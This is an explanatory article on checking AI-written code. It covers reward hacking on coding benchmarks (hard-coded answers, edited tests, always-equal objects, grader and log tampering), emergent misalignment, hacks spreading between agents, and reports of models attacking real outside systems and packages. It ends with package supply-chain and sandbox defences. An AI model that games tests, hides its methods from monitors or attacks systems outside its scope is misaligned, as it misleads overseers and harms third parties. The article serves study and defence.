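Lin and colleagues also use the hardware limit to score GPU kernels. The score is (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L)), where T is the measured time, L the hardware limit and B the time of an already optimised baseline. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. In the addition example, with a baseline of 4.5 milliseconds, a GPU kernel that took 4.0 milliseconds would score about 0.69. Speed-up over PyTorch is a poor substitute for this score because it had almost no correlation with distance from the limit across their benchmark. A GPU kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

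### How many submissions cheat

When Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimiser on all 235 SOL-ExecBench problems, their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. That figure doesn't include exploits the checks missed, and it may include mistaken flags. Some of the checks rely on a language model to read the code before it runs, but some submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer cannot read like ordinary code. Other submissions did 32-bit work at 16-bit precision and converted the result back. Lin and colleagues tightened the error tolerances in response, but they allow lower precision if the result stays within those tolerances.

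Because measured speed also serves as a training reward, some teams have their graders classify cheating separately. The grader in *MusaCoder* (2026) distinguishes it from compilation failures, crashes and wrong answers, so that training does not reward an exploit as a fast solution. This works only for exploits the grader recognises. KernelBench's developers report that new exploits appear after they patch the old ones, and that these are often harder to detect. They recommend inspecting any high-scoring output by hand. Lin and colleagues likewise require human review before a submission can become a new baseline.

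## Coding agents trained and scored on test results

Companies use test results to rank and train coding agents. BenchJack found working exploits for many of these tests, but its operators had told it to look for them. Coding agents at work aren't told to look for exploits, so researchers have had to measure separately how often they exploit a grader.

In June 2025, METR reported increasingly sophisticated cheating by OpenAI's o3 and other leading models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (cited in Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025, *ImpossibleBench*). One method was to replace the timing function, a trick that GPU benchmarks now check for.

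### The share of passes that are false

For a given task, let h be the share of attempts that solve it and pass, and f the share that pass without solving it. The grader accepts h + f of all attempts, so the false share of accepted artifacts is

f ÷ (h + f)

Suppose an agent solves a hard task in 2% of attempts and gets a false pass in 0.1%. In 10,000 attempts, it gets 200 genuine passes and 10 false ones, so about 5% of its passes are false. On an easier task that the agent solves half the time, with the same rate of false passes, only 0.2% of its passes are false. On a task that the agent cannot solve, every pass is false.

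Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of one, an agent that tries an unsolvable task 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one false pass. Someone who keeps running the agent on an unsolved problem until something passes will probably end up with a false solution, and could easily mistake it for a breakthrough.

### EvilGenie: tests the agent can edit

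*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, made cheating easy and measured how often agents did it. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a blank solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all four. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents.

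Cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote expected answers into its code on 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did, but it altered the test script once. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but all three agents cheated far more often when the tests were faulty.

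Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on about a fifth of the sound problems. Such a program might work on small inputs but return 0 for every large one. The researchers don't count this as reward hacking, since it may be an honest best effort, but if the program passes the tests, the user still has a false pass.

By the study's figures, about 70 of Claude Code's solutions to the sound problems passed every visible test. The held-out tests rejected six of these, of which three were heuristic solutions, two were honest but flawed attempts and one had hard-coded answers. Three more heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests too. Adding the held-out tests reduced the share of false passes among accepted solutions from 9 in 70 (13%) to 3 in 64 (5%).

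The hidden tests were less useful for finding reward hacking. Across the three agents, only two of the five cases on sound problems showed the expected pattern of passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. Two more failed both sets. In the fifth, where Gemini altered the script, the submitted solution was correct anyway.

Checking for edited files had a different weakness, in that it could flag correct solutions. Gemini deleted the test script in six cases after writing a correct solution, probably because it had learned in training to tidy up. An edited or missing test file is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the solution is wrong.

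Language models that read the submitted code did best. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the set contained only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. People reviewed mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged, so the count could leave out a trick that fooled every detector.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

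Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems so that no solution could satisfy both the tests and the written description. In one version, they changed a single expected answer. For the sorting function, such a test might expect 3, 1, 2 to become 1, 3, 2. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

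Since h is zero on these tasks, any pass is a false pass and the pass rate measures f directly. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the team ran the altered tests on the developers' fix and on an empty patch, and discarded any task where either passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. These figures do not mean that GPT-5 cheats on most ordinary tasks. The 76% is more comparable to results on EvilGenie's nine faulty problems than to results on its 145 sound ones, though even the faulty problems involved different projects, tools and prompts.

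Models cheated more on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because a shortcut through a complicated project also takes time to work out. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose modestly, from 80% to 83%, as did cheating on the contradictory versions, from 33% to 38%.

A false pass does not always show an intention to cheat. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The model followed the test and called this backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not determine whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. The explanation also convinced the language model monitoring for cheating.

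Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the false passes on LiveCodeBench. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In the earlier example with h = 2% and f = 0.1%, a monitor that caught 60% of false passes and never rejected a genuine solution would cut the false share from about 5% to about 2%. On an unsolvable task, it would let fewer artifacts through, but all of them would still be false.

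Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It was less effective with GPT-5 and o3, which also wrote code that detected a particular test or returned objects that compare as equal to anything.

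The evidence is mixed on whether cheating is increasing. Rogero (2026), writing for the advocacy and research institute MIRI, concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues, who tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found no significant trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, so the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

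### When the verdict is also the reward

In reinforcement learning, a grader gives a false pass the same reward as a genuine one. If a model cannot solve a training task, it earns rewards only through false passes, so anything it learns from those rewards is how to cheat.

This makes faulty training tasks harmful. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, used a language-model agent to judge whether each task had clear instructions and suitable tests. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Some tests checked something unrelated to the request, and others required the model to reproduce a typo. Training without the faulty tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

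The Qwen team had removed later project history from its training tasks and cut off the network where a task did not need it, but agents still found shortcuts. They retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. They tampered with tests in 3.7% of attempts, and 47% of those passed. These figures suggest that reward in these environments favoured copying an answer over changing the tests, but this is a correlation, and agents may tamper mostly when they are already stuck.

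The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. Every so often, another agent reviewed recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added any that recurred to the monitor's list. The average results on three versions of SWE-bench were:

| Training | Passed, not flagged | Passed, flagged | Flagged share of passes |
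|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitor | 40.22% | 28.57% | 42% |
| With monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 0.9% |

The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at passes would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. The last column is an imperfect estimate of false passes, because a flagged patch may still work if the agent copied it from the developers' fix. The same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement, so if the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor did not recognise, attempts that used it would count as clean.

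### Cheating during OpenAI's training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI reported that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident, based on a review of the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and evaluation attempts. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts, since developers often want an agent to find an efficient one.

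In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library using only a tool that compared its outputs with those of the original. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. It used this access to copy the library into its submission, and the grader rewarded it.

Another task asked for a social media post with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward for that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing also increased over one of the training runs. It says faults in its infrastructure and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

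To hide how they had obtained an answer, some models tried to erase or alter their message logs, insert malicious code into the grader's container, or print text meant to mislead the grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read, and that it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This supports keeping logs outside the agent's reach, but intact logs don't guarantee a correct verdict, as the reward for the copied library shows.

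OpenAI could identify many of these attempts because the models described them openly in their reasoning. It now plans to monitor that reasoning during training, penalise exploitation of faulty graders more consistently, and set thresholds for intervening in a training run.

### Effects beyond the tests

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also misbehave in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its production models. The model learned to cheat on the tests. In separate evaluations, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims.

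Three remedies reduced the wider effects: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means stating in the training instructions that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. This is meant to make the model less likely to associate cheating with misconduct in general.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with publicly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding on inoculation. In a discussion of the work, one of the three researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates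 and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic study, trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be exploitable. In simulated evaluations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand, so its misconduct seems to have been aimed at the immediate score. Because the researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

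EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect their choice of model was the reason. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

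In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the misbehaviour was. It has since added a test with no permitted solution, and is repairing or removing training environments that encourage cheating.

### Reward hacking that spreads between agents

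Agents increasingly work in groups and may reuse each other's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied whether cheating can spread this way. They trained four small, publicly available models on programming-contest problems with a grader that ran the submission and pytest together. A submission could end the tests early with a success signal, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or falsify pytest's report, as the SWE-bench exploit did.

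A second, stricter grader ran the solution in a separate process and compared its answers as plain text. The team counted a submission as a reward hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one. All four models learned to cheat during training when they had first read documents about the test environment. In another version, instructions that described and forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not stop it.

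The two Qwen models' reasoning hid these hacks or presented them as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning did so in almost 100%. OpenAI observed models openly describing their deception, but that may not carry over to other models.

Hu and colleagues then showed code from the cheating agents to other agents as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5% of its own submissions after seeing three submissions from a trained Qwen model on other tasks, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, but when its first attempt failed and it could revise its code using the test report, it cheated in 14% to 25% of those cases. Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans.

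Whether the habit grows depends partly on how well the receiving agents can solve the task. When hacks are still rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing submissions by roughly

R = k × a ÷ u

Here k is the number of passing examples an agent sees, a is its chance of producing a hack if exactly one of them contains a hack, and u is its chance of passing if none does. Suppose an agent sees five examples and a is 4%. If u is 10%, R is 2 and the share of hacks doubles. If u is 50%, R is 0.4 and the hacks die out. Honest solutions dilute hacks, as in the earlier formula, but hard tasks yield few honest solutions. Hu and colleagues estimated that on hard tasks R was above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the copied code included comments justifying the hack.

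In another experiment, a separate agent reviewed each submission. The reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the weak grader had passed the code. A reviewer should therefore judge the code before seeing the test verdict.

### Instructions and ways to report a broken test

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating, at least with some models. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain faulty tests. Under the strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

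Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents a way to end the task by flagging it for a human. This lowered GPT-5's cheating on those tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this idea with eight newer models on EvilGenie's nine faulty problems. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against editing tests and hard-coding answers, and some had both. Each figure below comes from 360 runs.

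| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No addition | 23.6% |
| One-line instruction against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both measures, the agents solved about as many problems as before, and six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. Only the two Gemini models still cheated. Agents used the reporting tool in 16% of runs when they had it alone and in 26% when they also had the policy. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly named the fault. A test author could use such reports to repair the task, which would remove the reason for cheating.

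Nine problems from one benchmark are a narrow basis for a general rule. Gomez also excluded six other models because they rarely cheated to begin with. The prompt told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so part of the tool's effect may come from that sentence.

Gomez's figures do not count false passes either, because an agent that edited a test file counted as cheating even if its solution was correct. This happened in 70 runs across the four main conditions, more than a third of the runs counted as cheating there. With both the policy and the tool in place, 15 of the 19 remaining cases involved edited test files. A grader can undo those edits by restoring the original files before scoring, as SWE-bench does.

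## Package installation: code that runs before the first test

Restoring the original test files undoes any edits to them, but a patch can also bring in outside code that runs before the tests, just by adding one line to the project's list of dependencies. The package on that line may come from a stranger, and it often requires packages by other strangers, which the installer fetches automatically.

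### One new dependency in a Python project

Suppose an AI system fixes a program that reads spreadsheets, and its patch adds one dependency. The tester installs the package with pip, Python's standard installer, which fetches it from the public registry PyPI. The tester then starts pytest. Outside code may run at six points before the first test begins.

| Moment | Whose code may run | What it can reach |
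|---|---|---|
| Choosing versions | The build script of a package published only as source code, because pip may have to run it to learn what else the package requires | The tester's files and the network |
| Installation | The same build script, and any build tools it asks for | The same, plus the other installed packages |
| Compilation | The machine's own compiler, and any program the build script starts | The same, plus the machine code that the project will later use |
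| Starting Python | Start-up files from any installed package | Every Python program in that environment, including pytest |
| Test discovery | Pytest plug-ins from installed packages, and the project's configuration and test files | The process that reports the results |
| Import | All code outside functions in the new package and in the packages it imports | The same process |

A tester can avoid the first three by telling pip to accept only ready-built packages, which it unpacks without running their code. The other three remain, and a ready-built package may contain machine code that is hard to review.

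Malicious code can often steal more during installation than during the tests. A careful tester can disconnect the network before the tests start, but fetching packages requires a connection. Build servers also tend to hold credentials. The developer blog coderbyheart describes the usual attack. Someone steals publishing access to a package and releases an infected version, and build servers that install it within the hour run it with access to their credentials.

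Rejecting the patch afterwards does not undo what the install code did, so a patch that fails every test can do as much harm as one that passes. An installed package can also cause a false pass by interfering with pytest, as the SWE-bench exploit did. Someone reviewing the patch would see only the package's name.

### Install scripts in npm and build scripts in Rust

JavaScript developers install packages with npm, which GitHub maintains. For sixteen years, npm automatically ran scripts included in packages when it installed them, even if the developer hadn't chosen the package and another package required it. GitHub called these install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

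Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers packages that have no install script but contain native code, which npm used to compile automatically. Version 12 also blocks dependencies fetched directly from Git or from a web address unless the developer permits them. Git dependencies could previously run code during installation even when the developer had switched scripts off.

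npm's block on install scripts applies only to dependencies. The project's own scripts still run, as Stephane Robert's blog points out, and an AI-written patch can change them. npm also keeps the list of approved packages in `package.json`, alongside the dependencies, so a patch could add a package and approve its scripts in one edit. A tester should take the approvals from a copy that the patch cannot change, just as SWE-bench restores its test files.

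Rust packages may include a build script, a small program that Rust's build tool, Cargo, compiles and runs before it compiles the package itself. They may also include procedural macros, which run inside the compiler and generate code. Cargo runs both by default, with all the rights of the person who started the build, and has no equivalent of npm's new approval list. Many packages need their build scripts to find system libraries or compile C code, so a general ban would break a lot of projects. (Lean projects also have build files that run as programs.)

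npm and Cargo differ in when a package can first do harm. Under npm's old default, installing a package ran its scripts. Cargo can download packages from the Rust registry without running any of their code. That code runs later, when someone builds the project or even just has the compiler check it for errors. Some code editors start such a check as soon as a developer opens the project.

### Package names that models invent

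Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. An attacker can register one of these invented names on a public registry and wait for someone to install the package, a technique called slopsquatting.

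In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model, including the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named. Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Supplying them with retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%.

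If AI output contains an invented package name, pip usually finds nothing to install and the check fails harmlessly. An agent that runs pip itself can notice the error and choose a real package. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, pip installs the attacker's package. Looking up whether a package exists therefore doesn't catch this attack.

Such cases seem to be rare. Of 2,282 names the five models invented, 25 (1.1%) had appeared on a registry about six months later. One had contained malware. Churilov did not inspect 22 others, some of which may have been harmless or registered by researchers to keep attackers out. If 4.5% of package mentions are invented and 1.1% of those names later appear on a registry, about one mention in 2,000 names a package that was registered later. This assumes that models suggest the registered names as often as the others.

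All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious registration could affect users of several companies' models. Churilov's list of these names was public by accident for six months. Only one of the 104 was registered in that time, about the same share as among the unpublished names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

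Churilov's earlier results were about a fifth too high, partly because they counted import names as package names. In Python the two can differ, as with the package PyYAML, which provides a module called `yaml`. A tester who compares import statements with the registry's list of packages will raise false alarms for the same reason.

### Packages that spread when someone installs them

A familiar package can also suddenly become dangerous. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then using them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages, and a second wave followed in November. Daily Security Review's *npm v12 Disables Auto-Run Scripts to Cut Supply Chain Risk* attributes the spread to install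 scripts, which ran as soon as a developer installed an infected package, even if the developer never used it or ran a test.

An AI model has also uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Early in the run, the model reasoned that uploading a malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.

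The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. At least one was an automated scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to look for malware. Running the package exposed the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic mentions "automated scanners" but does not say how many there were or whether any developer installed the package. The incident is therefore weak evidence that people would trust a new package, though it does show how quickly automated systems may run one.

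The scanner's job was to run untrusted code, but the security company apparently treated PyPI packages as safe to install, so the scanner ran this one with access to real credentials. The incident harmed people outside the evaluation, although strictly speaking the model did not escape from a sandbox, because nothing blocked its connection.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models for this behaviour after an incident in its own evaluations in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The most serious of the 19 was an attempted supply-chain attack, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

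In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models in 100 simulated security challenges, running each one five times. Other language models simulated the computer systems and the people, so nothing reached the real internet. Each challenge listed the parts of the network that the agent was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not on the list. Most runs started from a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The researchers switched off the OpenAI classifiers that would normally block such attacks.

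GPT-6 Astra reached the stage of delivering malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. These figures appear to include deliveries that the simulated maintainer refused. They could also be too low for this test, because some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake account.

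The headline's phrase "told not to" is accurate only for a smaller follow-up test. In the main test, the instructions listed what was in scope but did not forbid everything else. For the follow-up, the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Because some attacks still happened, a tester could not rely on the added sentence to protect other people's systems.

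In those ten scenarios, Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Such replies are standard in automated evaluations, but a test operator could easily replace this one with a refusal for any action outside the stated scope.

The rates do not predict how often Astra would attack a real project. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Souly and colleagues think some of the attacks may have happened because the model recognised the simulation. Still, Anthropic's incident shows that a model can also mistake the real internet for a simulation. An agent with internet access could have written both the patch and the package, so a tester should find out who published any new dependency and when.

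### What the usual defences leave open

**Pinned hashes** guard against a package changing after someone has approved it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose hash does not match the one on the project's list. This would block an infected new release of an approved package, but not a package that was malicious from the start. If the AI system adds the dependency, it will probably add the hash too. The list also has to cover the tools needed to build each package, which are easy to overlook.

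Some installers also block very recent releases. According to Stephane Robert's blog, pnpm, an alternative to npm, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025 and has imposed a 24-hour wait on new releases by default since April 2026. npm offers a similar delay but leaves it off by default. A 24-hour wait would have blocked the package that Mythos 5 published, which was available for an hour. The wait helps only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, and whoever scans the package may have to take the risk of running it first.

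It helps to download the packages on one machine, without running them, and then build the project and run the tests on another machine that has no network access. This separation can fail if the download step also runs code. For example, pip's download command may run a source package's build script, so the tester should download only prebuilt packages.

Without a network connection, a malicious build script cannot send out stolen passwords or fetch more code. It can still damage local files, alter the test runner or hide code in the finished program that activates when a user runs it online. The tester also has to remove indirect connections, including any package proxy, because an internal server that fetches packages from outside still connects the build to the outside network.

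Switching off install scripts stops worms that depend on them, but the package's ordinary code still runs when the tests import it. If the same machine runs the tests a few seconds after installation, delaying malicious code until then gains little by itself. The setting is more useful when the package is installed on a developer's laptop or a server with valuable credentials and the tests run elsewhere.

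Deleting the test machine after each check prevents malicious code on it from surviving into the next one. An altered file can still reach another machine through a shared download cache, or through the finished program if somebody copies it out and uses it. Deletion also cannot recover a password that the code has already sent out, so the machine should hold only the credentials the check needs, which for most patches means none.

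For a single patch, the easiest precaution is often to refuse new dependencies unless the task requires one. If it does, a person can approve the package before any machine installs it. Manual approval would be impractical for thousands of training tasks, but their designers could supply a fixed set of packages in advance and run the installer without network access.

### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

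A ready-built package might also have been built from something other than the source code its developer published. A reproducible build lets people check this independently, because compiling the same source code produces bit-for-bit identical files. If the published package differs from their result, someone may have tampered with it. The check requires the same compiler version and settings, and developers have to remove sources of variation such as the time of the build. A match shows only that the package corresponds to its source code, which may itself be malicious.

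A match also proves less if everyone used the same compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument uses the fact that developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next.

1. Someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could notice this change.
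2. The attacker makes a second change. When the compiler recognises its own source code as the input, it adds both changes to the new compiler it produces.
3. The attacker builds this compiler, then removes both changes from the source code.
4. The source code is now clean, but the compiled compiler still contains the changes and adds them to every new version it builds.

Someone reading the source code of the compiler and the password program would not find the attack. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write, and noted that the same attack could work in other programs that handle code, such as an assembler. The compiler on the build machine is therefore part of the trusted base for the spreadsheet patch, even if a reviewer has read every line of the patch and the package.

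The computer scientist David Wheeler presented a reply, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and formally proved it in his 2009 dissertation. It uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its compiled version, T the second compiler, and A(s) the result of compiling s with A.

1. Compile s with A, and confirm that the result is A again: A(s) = A.
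2. Compile s with T to produce a new compiler, B = T(s).
3. Compile s with B to produce C = B(s).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will usually differ from A because T translates source code into different machine instructions. But if A has no hidden changes, A and B both do what s describes, so A(s) and B(s) should be identical, which means that C = A. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes and T does not add them, C will lack them and will not match A.

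The second compiler, T, does not have to be perfect or even generally trustworthy. It only has to translate s correctly and contain no hidden changes that affect this check. To defeat the method, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, which is harder if different groups wrote them. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as the independent one.

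The test also assumes that compilation gives the same result every time, that the tester has the exact source code and settings that produced A, and that the machine that runs and compares the compilers has not been compromised. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a date recorded during compilation. A match shows only that A corresponds to the source code s, so somebody still has to check s for malicious code.

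Few people checking one AI-written patch would do this themselves. But a compiler changes much less often than the patches it builds, so one organisation could run the comparison for each release and publish the hash of the compiler it checked. Testers could then check their own copy against that hash. They would still need the other defences for the new package, because a compiler that hasn't been tampered with will also compile malicious code.

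## What a sandbox isolates, and how SandboxEval tests it

A tester who trusts the compiler and has approved every package still has to run the patch. How much harm the patch can do depends on its sandbox, and sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle system calls.

### System calls

A running program can calculate and rearrange its own memory without help. For almost anything else, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sorting function can put 3, 1, 2 in order without any system calls, but to leak the machine's passwords, it would need system calls to open the password file, read it, connect to a server and send the contents.

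The operating-system kernel refuses requests that go beyond the user's rights, but a bug in the kernel can let a program exceed them. gVisor's *Security Model*, which documents an open-source sandbox, describes bugs behind system calls as the most common form of exploit. So besides refusing requests that the artifact doesn't need to make, a sandbox should keep the artifact away from as much of the kernel as possible, since any part may contain such a bug.

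Four kinds of isolation are common on Linux:

| Isolation | What carries out a permitted system call | Trusted base | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (seccomp, Landlock) | The host's operating-system kernel | That operating-system kernel and the rules | Someone has to fit the rules to each program |
| Container (Docker) | The host's operating-system kernel | That operating-system kernel, the container software and its settings | Little extra computing, but weak isolation |
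| gVisor | A separate program that imitates an operating-system kernel | That program, the software that starts it, and the few host functions it uses | Slower system calls, and some programs do not work |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A second operating-system kernel inside the virtual machine | The processor, the program that runs the virtual machine, and the host functions it uses | Memory for each machine, and time to start it |

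### Seccomp and Landlock

Linux lets a process give up rights before it runs untrusted code. Seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock limits which folders a process can use and which network ports it can connect to. A tester could use Landlock to let the sorting function read only Python's files. Comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, relies on Landlock.

A process cannot remove its Landlock restrictions once they are applied, and every process it starts inherits them (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). But the restrictions do not apply to files the process opened beforehand. If a test program opens the file of expected answers, restricts itself and then loads the artifact, the artifact may still be able to read the answers.

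The host's operating-system kernel still carries out every permitted system call, so a bug in the code behind one remains exploitable. Strict filters help, but a filter that suits one project may break another project's tests. gVisor's developers note that a single filter for most programs would have to expose most of the kernel.

Landlock has also had flaws. One let a process widen its access rights by renaming or linking files if somebody had moved a folder out of the part of the file system that the process was using. Landlock now checks the rules for both the folder's actual location and the place through which the process reached it.

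### Containers share an operating-system kernel

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux versions going back to 2017. According to Docker (2026), it let an ordinary program change the kernel's in-memory copies of files, including files the program only had permission to read. Containers that use the same image layers share those copies.

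One artifact could therefore affect the verdict on another. SWE-bench builds its images in layers, so containers for different tasks can share the same language tools. On a machine with the flaw, a patch being tested in one container could in principle have altered the Python files that another container was using to grade a different patch. Checking the second patch would not have revealed the cause.

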